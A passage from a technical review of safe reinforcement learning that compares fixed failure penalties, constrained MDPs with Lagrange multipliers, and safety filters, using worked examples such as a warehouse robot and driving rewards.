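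They suggest choosing the true penalty first, based on the acceptable risk. Training can then start with a smaller penalty and raise it gradually to the true value. The smaller penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and the final reward still reflects the intended risk. They did not test this schedule, and they leave showing that agents can learn from rewards that pass their checks to further work.

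### Where the stated price misleads

An explicit penalty covers only the failures that the designer thought to include. Any other failure leaves the reward unchanged unless it affects another part of it. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving reward should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. By their admittedly subjective judgement, all ten reward functions left out at least one. A car that brakes safely but so late that it frightens its passengers might lose no reward.

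A single penalty can also cover several different failures. One of the ten reward functions subtracts 1 whenever an episode ends, whether the car has hit something, strayed too far from its path, run a red light or stopped for no reason. Someone reading a log of this penalty could tell that the car had failed, but not which of these failures had occurred.

In other cases, one failure triggers several penalties. The town-driving reward, from a system called CIRL, subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle and 100 for each step in the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crashing car spends one second, or ten steps, in that lane. The total penalty for the crash is then 1,100, which is 11 times the penalty listed for a collision.

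Overlapping terms also make a penalty harder to adjust. Suppose a reward function subtracts 100 for a collision and another 30 for the resulting repairs. Halving the collision penalty lowers the total only from 130 to 80. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car itself. The designer can then remove the last part, because the repair term already covers it.

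Conversely, a penalty understates how strongly the reward discourages failure when most of the deterrent comes from ending the episode, as in the benchmark walking tasks. A reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for the maximum collision damage, as Knox and colleagues describe it. The maximum damage therefore cancels the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip also loses the 500 it would have earned on the rest of the way. A reader who looked only at the collision term would underestimate the reward lost in that crash by a factor of about 25 million.

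Discounting also changes the indifference point. Knox and colleagues leave it out because they regard it as an aid to learning, not part of the task, but most of the systems they studied used it in training. Suppose the 10-kilometre trip takes 600 seconds, the car earns its reward at a constant rate, and the discount factor is 0.99 per second. The table shows the indifference point at the start of the trip, with a penalty of 100.

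| When the crash happens | Indifference point without discounting | Indifference point with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| In the first second | one trip in 11 | one trip in 61 |
| Halfway | one trip in 10.5 | one trip in 3 |

A crash halfway through the trip is 300 seconds from the start, so only 5 per cent of its penalty counts there. An immediate crash incurs the full penalty, while discounting shrinks the reward for finishing the trip from 10 to 1.7. The same penalty of 100 can therefore correspond to very different levels of acceptable risk within a single trip.

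Even a correct reading of the penalty describes the reward, not the trained agent. An agent may crash often because the reward makes crashing worthwhile or because it has learned badly. Its average return helps to distinguish the two. With a penalty of 100, a car that crashes on one trip in five averages −12, which is worse than parking, so it has learned badly. A car that crashes on one trip in 20 averages 4.5, so it has no reason under this reward to stop driving. Only three of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping reported returns, which makes it difficult to distinguish the two causes in the other five.

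The practical advantages of an explicit penalty are therefore smaller than they first appear. Software can log crashes whether or not the reward includes them. The penalty is easy to change in the code, but the crash risk it treats as acceptable can also change without any change to the penalty. For example, raising the reward for a trip from 10 to 20 moves the indifference point from one crash in 11 trips to one in six.

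Knox and colleagues suggest making penalties easier to judge by expressing every term of the reward in money. Government agencies already put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If a 10-kilometre trip is worth $10 and a death is valued at $11.6 million, driving is worthwhile as long as it causes no more than about one death per 11.6 million kilometres. People can debate whether that rate is acceptable, which is difficult with a unitless penalty of 100. But someone still has to choose a monetary value for outcomes such as frightening a passenger.

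### Giving each failure its own label

Some newer designs record more information about failures than a single number can. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 runs of robot arms attempting 85 tasks. They defined 36 types of failure, such as handling the wrong object, losing a grip or entering a forbidden region, and 15 kinds of unmet goal. They then trained a model to estimate, from images and text, how far a task has progressed, whether it has succeeded and which failures have occurred.

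A successful run earns a reward of about 2, half for progress and half for success. When the model detects a type of failure with a confidence of at least 0.8 on two checks in a row, the reward falls by 0.025 times the confidence. Each type counts once per run, and these penalties can't exceed 0.10 in total. If the goal is unmet at the end, the reward falls by up to another 0.05.

A log of this reward can show that the robot lost its grip, where an ordinary log would show only a lower score. But the penalties don't reflect how serious a failure was, because all 36 types have the same one. A prohibited collision carries the same penalty as closing the gripper too early. If a failed run earns nothing, a prohibited collision increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than about 1.25 percentage points.

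The labels can also be wrong. On test runs, about 11 per cent of the failure types the model flagged did not match the reference labels. Another AI model drafted those reference labels, and its labels matched human judgement 82 per cent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues used the reward to train robot policies on five simulated tasks. The policies succeeded in 50.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 40.8 per cent for policies that received only the simulator's success signal. Policies trained with a learned reward that had no failure penalties succeeded in 40.0 per cent, but that reward came from a separately trained model, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference. The researchers used only one random seed for policy training. They measured the robots' success and did not test whether the labels help people understand or correct a reward.

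### Separate values for reward and punishment

In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) train an agent that learns one value function from positive rewards and another from negative ones. In their simulated mazes, a wheeled robot receives 5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for a collision, so reaching the goal offsets ten collisions before discounting.

Maps of the punishment values show low-value zones around obstacles, which a single combined value might hide. These maps are easy to misread because the punishment value belongs to a policy that seeks out punishment. It indicates roughly how badly things could go from each position if the robot tried to collide, not how much punishment to expect from its actual behaviour.

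The split also depends only on the sign of a step's total reward. If a step earned 0.6 for progress and lost 0.5 for a collision, the total would be 0.1 and the collision would not affect the punishment value. In a task with several kinds of failure, all of them would feed into the same value, so the design would not separate one kind from another.

The stated rewards and penalties don't determine the robot's behaviour by themselves either. Each value function has its own policy, and the algorithm pulls the two policies towards each other with an adjustable strength. In a small grid maze with fixed rewards, Wang and Uchibe found that changing this strength shifted the best route between a short cut and more cautious paths.

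### Weights with a stated reason

*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward design "interpretable" if there is a proven reason for each weight. Its reward has four parts: a reward α for reaching a target, a guidance term for approaching it, a penalty λ for breaking a safety limit, and a deduction for time or effort. An episode ends when the agents reach the target, break the limit or run out of time.

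The best policy under this reward provably solves the original problem if three conditions hold. The penalty λ has to exceed α, so that a run that reaches the target but breaks the limit still loses reward overall. The guidance weight has to be zero. The cost has to be small enough that even the safe run with the highest cost earns a positive total. These conditions give a threshold penalty for this type of task, and an engineer can check each one.

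The researchers tested the design with three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without coming too close to one another. In the version that minimises movement, α was 10, λ was 10.5 and each move cost 0.12. A penalty a tenth as large led to more collisions, and one ten times as large led to more moves. They trained each version with three random seeds.

The proof applies only when nothing is random. If the same agents' moves sometimes went wrong, a designer would also need the indifference point, the collision rate at which acting and standing still have equal expected returns. A successful run with 20 moves earns 7.6, a collision earns at most −10.5, and standing still until time runs out earns 0, so acting would be worthwhile at collision rates of up to about 42 per cent. Ni and colleagues leave random disturbances to future work.

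## Fixed penalties compared with constraints and safety filters

If a designer wants an agent that never fails when it can avoid failing, any fixed penalty above the threshold is enough in a deterministic task. The designer may instead want an agent that fails no more often than a stated limit, such as one delivery in 100. A fixed penalty can't in general enforce such a limit, because its size doesn't determine a failure rate.

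The usual model for the second demand is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a cost that the algorithm totals separately from the reward. The best policy has the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 only when it fails, and failure ends the episode, the expected total cost is the probability of failure.

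### Two actions and one balancing penalty

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using an agent with only two actions. The safe action keeps the agent in place and gives a reward of 0. The unsafe action leads to a failed state on the next step, with a reward of 1, and the agent receives the penalty p one step later. With a discount factor of 0.1, the reward is discounted to 0.1 and the penalty to 0.01p.

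The designer sets a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk, in which a failure on the next step counts as 0.1. If θ is the probability of the unsafe action, the risk is 0.1θ, so θ can be at most 0.1. The task return is also 0.1θ, so the best permitted policy picks the unsafe action 10 per cent of the time.

With a penalty instead of a limit, the agent maximises

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

| Penalty p | Score of the unsafe action | Optimal θ | Discounted risk (limit 0.01) |
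|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 0.1 |
| 11 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty below 10, the agent always fails, which is ten times the permitted risk. Above 10, it never fails, but it gives up the return that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 10, both actions and every mixture of them score 0, so the policy the designer wants is optimal, but so is one that always fails. This balancing penalty does not depend on the limit, and would still be 10 if the limit were 0.02 or 0.05.

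(These formulas treat the choice as a single decision. If the agent chose again on every step, the limit would allow the unsafe action about 9 per cent of the time, but all mixtures would still tie at p = 10.)

The warehouse robot has the same problem. Suppose its operator accepts a fall on 1 per cent of deliveries. The short cut takes 8 steps instead of 20 but ends in a fall 5 per cent of the time, so the best permitted policy takes it on one delivery in five, chosen at random. This returns −17.6 on average before any penalty, compared with −20 for the safe route. With a penalty below 240, the robot always takes the short cut and falls five times as often as the limit allows. Above 240 it never takes the short cut, which keeps it within the limit but uses 2.4 more steps per delivery than the best permitted policy. The Minmax penalty doesn't help, since it is designed to give the lowest possible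 failure rate, and an indifference point is based only on the choice between acting and declining to act.

### Why strong duality does not remove the problem

Constrained Markov decision processes have a property called strong duality. If we charge the agent only for risk above the limit and choose the penalty that makes its best score lowest, that score equals the best return that any policy can earn within the limit. This equality does not guarantee that the right penalty solves the constrained problem. In the two-action example, we charge only for risk above the limit by giving back 0.001p, the discounted penalty for the permitted risk. The agent's best score then falls from 0.1 at p = 0 to 0.01 at p = 10, and rises again for larger penalties. The lowest score, 0.01, is also the best return that any policy can earn within the limit.

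But the equality of scores guarantees only that at least one of the policies that are optimal at p = 10 respects the limit and earns the best permitted return. A learning algorithm may find a different one, because all the optimal policies earn the same penalised return.

A limit of zero avoids the difficulty because it only restricts which actions are available. Massiani and colleagues point out that the task becomes an ordinary Markov decision process inside the viability kernel, and such a process always has a deterministic optimal policy. When the penalty is above the threshold, safe and fatal actions no longer tie in value.

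In other parts of machine learning, sometimes no fixed penalty weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals that level. If we minimise cos x + c·sin x instead, any weight c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is needlessly strict. At c = 1, the minimum is at both endpoints and nowhere between them.

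### A penalty that changes during training

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on the cost that the algorithm adjusts as it trains. The agent maximises r − λc, where c is the cost on each step and λ is the multiplier. After each batch of experience, the algorithm measures the average total cost J and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below. If c is 1 on failure, λ is simply a failure penalty whose size changes. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes it as a learned price for breaking the constraint.

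With a constraint, the designer chooses a limit instead of a penalty, which can save a lot of trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable fixed penalty weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the same problem in one.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a limit of 0.01 and η = 100, and that it switches to the best route as soon as λ changes. At λ = 239.5 it takes the short cut and falls on 5 per cent of deliveries, so λ rises by 4, to 243.5. The robot then takes the safe route and never falls, so λ drops by 1 after each batch and is back at 239.5 four batches later. Over these five batches, the robot falls on 1 per cent of deliveries, which is the limit.

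But no policy in this cycle has a failure rate of 1 per cent. If the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the robot will fall on either 5 per cent of deliveries or none. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Under stated conditions, an agent meets its limits in the long run and earns close to the best possible return if it keeps updating its multipliers and always follows a best policy for their current values. However, its policies need not settle on an optimal one.

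In one example, an agent patrols two regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each, and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. If all three places earn the same reward, every policy earns the same total, including one that never leaves the first region. No other fixed weighting of the rewards reliably produces the required patrol. The proposed remedy is to give the policy the multipliers that weight the rewards as an extra input, and to keep updating them after training. When the agent's time in a region falls below the quota, that region's multiplier rises and the agent goes there.

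### Why the multiplier overshoots

Real agents take many updates to change their behaviour, which makes the swings larger. Suppose an agent starts training with a cost far above the limit. The multiplier grows as long as the cost is above the limit, even when the cost is falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the multiplier is larger than necessary, so the agent becomes too cautious. The multiplier then shrinks until the agent starts breaking the limit again.

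The same pattern occurs in integral control, in which a controller responds to accumulated error. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) add one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing, so the multiplier can respond immediately to a violation and react to a rising cost before violations accumulate.

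These extra terms have their own settings to tune. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that settings rarely transfer well from one task to another. Their method estimates and corrects for changes in cost caused by noise and by the changing policy. It also starts with a loose limit, equal to the agent's current cost, and smoothly tightens it to the real one. They report up to 74 per cent fewer violations and up to 67 per cent lower average costs. The loose limit makes training steadier by permitting early violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.

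### From Reward Constrained Policy Optimization to current benchmarks

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) made an influential early use of the multiplier with neural networks. Their algorithm updates the value estimate fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that each has nearly settled before the next moves far. They prove that the algorithm converges to a policy within the limit, provided that every policy that locally minimizes the discounted cost is also within the limit. The proof doesn't establish that this policy earns the highest return the limit permits.

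One test uses a Mars rover in a grid of rocks, where shorter routes pass more rocks and the rover sometimes moves in a random direction. A crash ends the episode with a reward of −λ, so λ is the failure penalty. The designer sets the highest acceptable chance of a crash, and the algorithm searches for the penalty. With limits of 1 and 50 per cent, the algorithm learned faster and more steadily than a standard method that used only the totals from complete runs.

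They also trained six simulated robots to keep their average motor torque below 25 per cent, and compared the adjustable multiplier with several fixed ones. The table gives torque, then reward, for three of the robots.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed λ = 0.1 | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |

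The same fixed weight was too small for Swimmer and so large for HalfCheetah that the robot achieved nothing. Agents trained with the adjusted multiplier ended close to the limit in both cases, but slightly above it on three of the six robots. On Walker2d, the agent trained with the adjusted multiplier earned far less reward than one with no penalty, which was already within the limit.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) make a more thorough comparison in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An expanded version of their study includes 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. For each task, they tried 25 fixed multipliers, with ten runs each, and picked the one whose cost curve crossed the limit. They compared this multiplier with the plain update and a version of Stooke and colleagues' controller, at two cost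 limits per task.

The average final cost was above the limit in 4 of the 16 settings for the plain update, and in 7 each for the controller and the best fixed multiplier. So adjusting the multiplier worked at least as well as a compute-intensive search for a fixed one, but no method reliably stayed within the limit. In a task where a four-legged robot has to keep its speed down, the cost limit was 25. The fixed multiplier gave a cost of 0.5 and a return of −2,602, the plain update 27.8 and 3,387, and the controller 18.6 and 3,332. Spoor and colleagues tested the controller with only one group of settings, which left out the term for the rate of change, so better tuning might improve it.

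Costs also varied widely between runs. For HalfCheetah at the same limit, the plain update's cost averaged 22.3 with a standard deviation of 15.1, so a method that meets the limit on average can easily produce a robot that exceeds it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

### Penalising only the runs that exceed the limit

A limit on the average cost also permits very bad individual runs. For example, a policy meets a limit of 25 if its cost is 0 on 99 runs and 2,500 on the hundredth. One way to control individual runs is to include the cost accumulated so far in the agent's state. The policy can then become more careful as the total approaches the limit, whereas an ordinary policy takes the same action in the same place whatever the total.

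Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, combine this extra input with a penalty. While the total cost is within the limit, the agent receives its ordinary reward. On the step that takes the total over the limit, it loses λ times the total cost so far, and after that it loses λ times each further cost. They scale these penalties up to cancel the discounting. A run that ends within the limit therefore incurs no penalty, and a run whose total cost D exceeds the limit incurs a penalty of λD. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, penalizes every unit of cost, including those the limit allows.

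Their main theorem gives a size of λ above which every optimal policy keeps its expected cost within the limit d:

λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ_safe)/φ.

Ψ* is the best return without any constraint, and Ψ_safe is the best return of a policy that stays within the limit on every run. φ is d minus the largest expected cost of any policy, counting only the runs that stay within the limit.

The proof resembles the earlier ones for fixed penalties. A policy that stays within the limit on every run incurs no penalty, so an optimal policy must score at least Ψ_safe. It can't earn more than Ψ* before penalties, so its expected penalty is at most Ψ* − Ψ_safe. Dividing by λ shows that runs over the limit contribute at most φ to the expected cost. Runs within the limit contribute at most d − φ, so the total is at most d.

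If some policy can have a total cost of exactly d on every run, φ is zero and the formula gives no finite λ. A large enough λ still exists if the task has finitely many states and actions and some policy can stay within the limit on every run, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to rule out. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), another version of this work, extends the method to several limits by tracking each cost separately and giving each its own λ.

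The theorem guarantees a policy within the limit, but not the best such policy, as the paper's example shows. An agent chooses among three routes and must give each at least a 10 per cent chance. Two routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, the third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit on average cost is 4. The third route becomes the better choice when λ is above 1 with the augmented penalty, or above 2.5 with an ordinary multiplier. In either case, the agent then takes the third route 80 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 4 and an average cost of 3.4. (The paper gives the cost as 3.8, but its numbers give 3.4.) The best policy within the limit would take the third route half the time and earn an average reward of 5.5.

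Jiang and colleagues say that standard multiplier methods do not guarantee that raising the penalty will eventually produce a policy within the limit. The contrast is weaker for exactly optimal policies, because a very large fixed multiplier makes the agent minimise its expected cost, which also meets the limit if any policy can. The practical difference is that the agent may then avoid even costs that the limit permits.

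In experiments on two navigation tasks, an algorithm called Safe SAC earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within a cost limit of 15. Besides using a penalty, Safe SAC rejects actions that it predicts will exceed the limit, so the penalty alone may not explain the result.

*Saute RL* (2022) applies the idea more strictly, aiming to keep almost every run within the limit. The table gives its safety costs while training a simulated car to drive to a goal.

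| Method | Average safety cost | Exceeded on 10% of runs | Exceeded on 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Multiplier with Stooke and colleagues' controller | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The controller lowered the average, but its worst runs were worse than with no safety method. Sauté has an advantage partly because the multiplier methods are designed to control only the average. Sauté lost little on the task, scoring 2.81 compared with 2.96 for the agent without a safety method.

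### Overriding unsafe actions

A safety filter is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, and replaces the action if it is unsafe. For the braking car, a filter would apply the brakes whenever the learner's next action would leave too little room to stop. Engineers often assume that a filter reduces performance, because it restricts what the agent can try and may interrupt it repeatedly.

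Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this drawback can be avoided. They define the safe set as the largest set of states that some policy can guarantee the agent never leaves. In a deterministic task, this is the viability kernel. A perfect filter allows an action if every possible outcome stays in the safe set, and otherwise replaces it with one that meets this condition.

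According to the theorem, three things hold if the agent trains with a perfect filter from the start and treats the filter as part of its environment. The agent never leaves the safe set during training, however badly it behaves. Any algorithm that would converge in an ordinary task with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered one. And a policy that is optimal in the filtered task earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails, as long as the same filter stays in place.

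This is because the filter leaves every safe action available and gives every unsafe action the same effect as some safe one. The agent can therefore behave in exactly the ways a safe policy can, and ordinary reward maximisation finds the best of them without a penalty.

This also means that the learned policy may be dangerous without the filter. If the warehouse robot steers towards the ledge and the filter turns it back onto the route, the robot loses no reward by steering that way again. The designer therefore can't remove the filter after training and expect the robot to stay away from the ledge. A sufficient failure penalty, in contrast, gives the policy an incentive to avoid the ledge even without a filter.

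Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it followed a circle inside a square wall. They trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe, then built two filters from it. One filter uses a learned estimate of whether the situation is safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can then stop without hitting anything.

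The filter that simulated ahead allowed no violations in either task over five training runs. The filter that relied on the learned estimate allowed some, because the estimate was sometimes wrong, but fewer than either method without a filter. Those two methods were CPO, a constrained method, and soft actor-critic with episodes that ended on a violation. The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as both. On the circle task, the agent whose filter simulated ahead also learned faster and earned more than the rest, perhaps because it didn't waste experience driving into the wall.

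The experiment supports the theorem but doesn't test it exactly, because neither filter was perfect and neither comparison method had an explicit failure penalty above the threshold. The filter with no violations may block safe actions if the fallback policy can't stop the car after them, so the proof doesn't guarantee that this filter won't reduce performance. The unfiltered soft actor-critic agent had only the implicit penalty of losing its future rewards.

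### What each method has to know

A perfect filter requires the safe set, which designers usually don't have. Oh and colleagues note that exact numerical methods for finding it don't scale beyond about six continuous state variables, while their car has more than 40 observations. Simulating ahead is a practical substitute, but it requires an accurate simulator, a fallback policy and a known safe state. For a car, that state can be a stop, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, so its designer would have to find another, such as a circling pattern clear of terrain.

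A failure penalty requires none of this. The software only has to recognise a failure when it happens, and the designer can calculate a sufficient penalty without knowing which states are safe. But the agent has to learn which states are dangerous, and without an accurate model or earlier data it learns this by failing. The guarantee also applies only to the optimal policy at the end of training, whereas a valid filter prevents failures from the first step. If a failure destroys an expensive robot, avoiding failures during training matters more than any difference in final performance.

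The violation counts for the filters cover only the training of the driving policy, not the earlier training of the fallback policy, which Oh and colleagues did in the simulator. The fallback policy can be reused for any number of tasks, as long as the car's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

A designer could also combine the two approaches by learning a safe value function in a simulator and using it as a filter on the real machine, since the function can show which states are viable. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under additional smoothness conditions, a safe value function yields a control barrier function, a standard tool for building filters.

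Randomness is a bigger problem for filters than for penalties. A perfect filter blocks the slippery end of the warehouse short cut even if the robot would slide there only once in a million deliveries. If every route had some chance of a fall, however small, the safe set would be empty and no perfect filter could exist. A penalty would still make the robot weigh the risks, and a constraint would still limit the total risk.

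### Should safety be part of the reward?

Some researchers argue that safety requires only a single reward with a large enough penalty for failure. Massiani and colleagues argue that more elaborate definitions of safety are neither necessary nor easier when the agent can reliably stay within a safe region. The threshold theorem supports this view, and it lets a designer use any standard learning algorithm, without a second value function or a multiplier to stabilise. Massiani and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed CPO on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. That evidence probably concerns adjustable penalties rather than fixed ones, because Spoor and colleagues describe the competitive methods in the original Safety Gym study as Lagrangian.

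A penalty can also represent how bad a failure is, which a limit on the failure rate can't. Suppose a fall sets the warehouse back by 1,000 steps of work. Each use of the short cut then saves 12 steps but loses an average of 50 to falls, so the robot should never take it. With a limit of 1 per cent, the best constrained policy still takes it on one delivery in five, because that saves the most steps the limit allows. If a fall loses only 100 steps, the short cut is worth taking every time, but the limit prevents this. A designer who can estimate the harm from a failure should therefore set the penalty to match it.

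The opposing view is that many safety requirements are fixed levels, such as those in a building code or an operating licence, which the operator may not trade for faster deliveries. Ramirez and colleagues argue that the problem should include such a requirement as a level, so that people can check whether the system meets it. Relaxing a limit from 1 to 2 per cent visibly changes the specification, whereas lowering a penalty from 300 to 200 looks like routine tuning even though it can have a larger effect on the failure rate. In the warehouse, lowering the penalty by that amount would take the robot from no falls to falls on 5 per cent of deliveries.

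They apply this argument only to non-negotiable requirements, and accept that penalties suit softer preferences. They also acknowledge that a system can satisfy a constraint in training and violate it on new data. The accountability they describe therefore depends on someone measuring the failure rate after training. A designer who uses a fixed penalty can also publish a limit and measure the rate.

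Oh and colleagues also object to constraints on expected cost, because these still permit rare catastrophes on individual runs. They want the filter to handle safety and the reward to describe only the task. This gives the strongest protection if engineers can build a valid filter, but building one becomes the hard part. An error in the safe set can cause a failure that the reward does not discourage.

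Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different requirements in mind. For a deterministic machine that should never fail, the theory gives no reason to prefer a constraint to a large enough penalty, and the choice depends on whether failures during training are acceptable. For a stated failure rate above zero, a fixed penalty is suitable only if the designer is willing to search for the right value and measure the result. A designer can also combine a failure penalty with a filter. The filter prevents failures during training, and a penalty on each override discourages the agent from relying on it. But the override penalty changes the task the agent is optimising, so the theorem's guarantee of no lost performance would no longer apply automatically.

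## What the size of the penalty does to learning

In theory, every penalty above the threshold gives the same optimal policy, but a trained agent rarely reaches that policy, and the size of the penalty affects how close it gets and how long it takes. A designer who is unsure of the threshold therefore has a reason not to simply pick an enormous number.

### Why rare, large penalties are hard to learn from

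An agent learns the value of an action by averaging the rewards that follow it. If failures are rare and the penalty is huge, only a few samples contain the penalty, but each one moves the average a lot, so the average takes a long time to settle.

The warehouse short cut shows how long. It saves 12 steps, so the penalty has to exceed 12 divided by the chance of a fall before the safe route becomes better. At exactly that penalty, falls always cost the robot 12 per delivery on average, but the loss varies more between deliveries as falls become rarer:

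| Chance of a fall | Penalty | Standard deviation of the loss per delivery | Deliveries needed to estimate the average loss with a typical error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 52 | 2,700 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 119 | 14,000 |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 379 | 144,000 |

In all three cases, the robot falls about 140 times while it collects this data. A rougher estimate, with a typical error of 4, still takes about nine falls.

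Early in training, a few results can badly mislead the agent. Suppose the only route to the dock takes 20 steps, and the robot falls at the end of it once in 1,000 deliveries. The penalty for falling is 10,000, and staying put until time runs out scores −100. A delivery is worth about −30 on average, so the optimal policy delivers. After each delivery, the robot moves its estimate of that value a tenth of the way towards the new result. A single fall then lowers the estimate from −30 to about −1,030, which makes staying put look better. About 25 successful deliveries would bring the estimate back above −100, but the robot now sets off only when it happens to explore. With a penalty of 100, the same fall lowers the estimate from −20 to about −30, and the robot keeps delivering.

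This is one way into the inaction trap, in which an agent avoids penalties by doing nothing useful.

Neural networks can make the problem worse, because correcting one state's value also changes the values of similar states. If 1 per cent of each correction at the ledge carries over to the safe square beside it, a penalty of 25 lowers that square's value by 0.25. A penalty of 19,000 lowers it by 190, although the whole trip to the dock reduces the return by only 20. Networks usually learn by minimising squared errors, so one error of 10,000 counts as much as 100 million errors of 1. The network then sacrifices accuracy on the small differences between good and poor routes to fit the failures.

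This spreading also helps, because a network can learn from a few falls that the whole ledge is dangerous. A robot that stores a separate value for every square has to fall at each point along the ledge to learn the same thing.

### The penalty arrives after the failure

Until the first failure, the agent's rewards are the same whether the penalty is 10 or 10 million. A larger penalty may prevent repeats, but it can't prevent the first failure unless the agent can predict it. *Safe-support Q-learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) makes the same point about most safe reinforcement learning methods, including those based on constraints. Its method collects experience with a separate policy that is assumed never to leave a safe set.

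*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a theoretical exception. Its agent reasons about which environments it might be in and considers a large negative reward, −L, possible, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent avoids unfamiliar plans that might plausibly lead to −L, even though it has never received that reward. If its predicted value drops below a fixed level, a safe mentor takes over. Standard algorithms don't reason this way, so a large penalty doesn't have the same effect on them.

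### A range of penalties in a lava gridworld

Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the trade-off in a small grid with a goal, a wall and a lava square next to the agent's starting position. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its chosen action on a quarter of its steps. They trained the agent with Q-learning, varying the reward for entering the lava from 0 to −5.

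With small penalties, the trained agents often ended up in the lava, which also made their episodes short. As the penalty grew, they failed less often but took longer to train. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* found a similar pattern in simulated robots.

The gridworld agent stored its values in a table, so the spreading effect of neural networks can't explain the delay. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also report longer learning times in chain-walk, where they used value iteration, a method that calculates values from known probabilities and so has no sampling noise. Part of the delay comes from the size of the numbers, but without noise this part is small. An estimate that starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way to its target with each update comes within 0.01 of −5 after 59 updates, and within 0.01 of −5,000 after 125. The sweep stopped at −5, so it shows the direction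 of the effect but not what a penalty in the thousands would do.

### An agent that sets its own penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also propose an algorithm that chooses the penalty during training. The agent records the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest state values it has estimated, all starting at 0. When it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with the lowest state value minus the highest, or with the lowest reward so far if that is lower. Any standard algorithm that estimates values can learn from the changed rewards.

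This works for the warehouse robot when nothing is random. Its estimates eventually range from −20 at the start to 0, so the penalty for a fall is −20. Driving off the ledge then returns −21, slightly worse than docking.

Random outcomes are harder to handle. The formula for the Minmax penalty divides by controllability, but the algorithm omits this division. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect accidental failures to compensate, because these failures lower the value estimates and so widen the gap. In the lava gridworld, the learned penalties increased with the chance of a slip, within a range of roughly 1 to 3. But on the short cut with a 5 per cent chance of failure, a penalty of 20 lowers an accurate estimate by only 1. The penalty would rise to about 21, while the robot needs one above 240 to choose the safe route. Errors in the estimates might push the penalty higher, but nothing ensures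 that it would reach the threshold.

In other tasks, the penalty can grow too large. A state one step before an unavoidable failure has a value of minus the penalty. If the highest value is positive, the gap between the highest and lowest values is wider than the penalty, so the agent raises the penalty, which lowers that state's value again. The penalty can keep growing as long as the agent visits such states. It also never shrinks, because the agent keeps the most extreme values it has ever estimated, including early mistakes.

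### The learned penalty in Safety Gym

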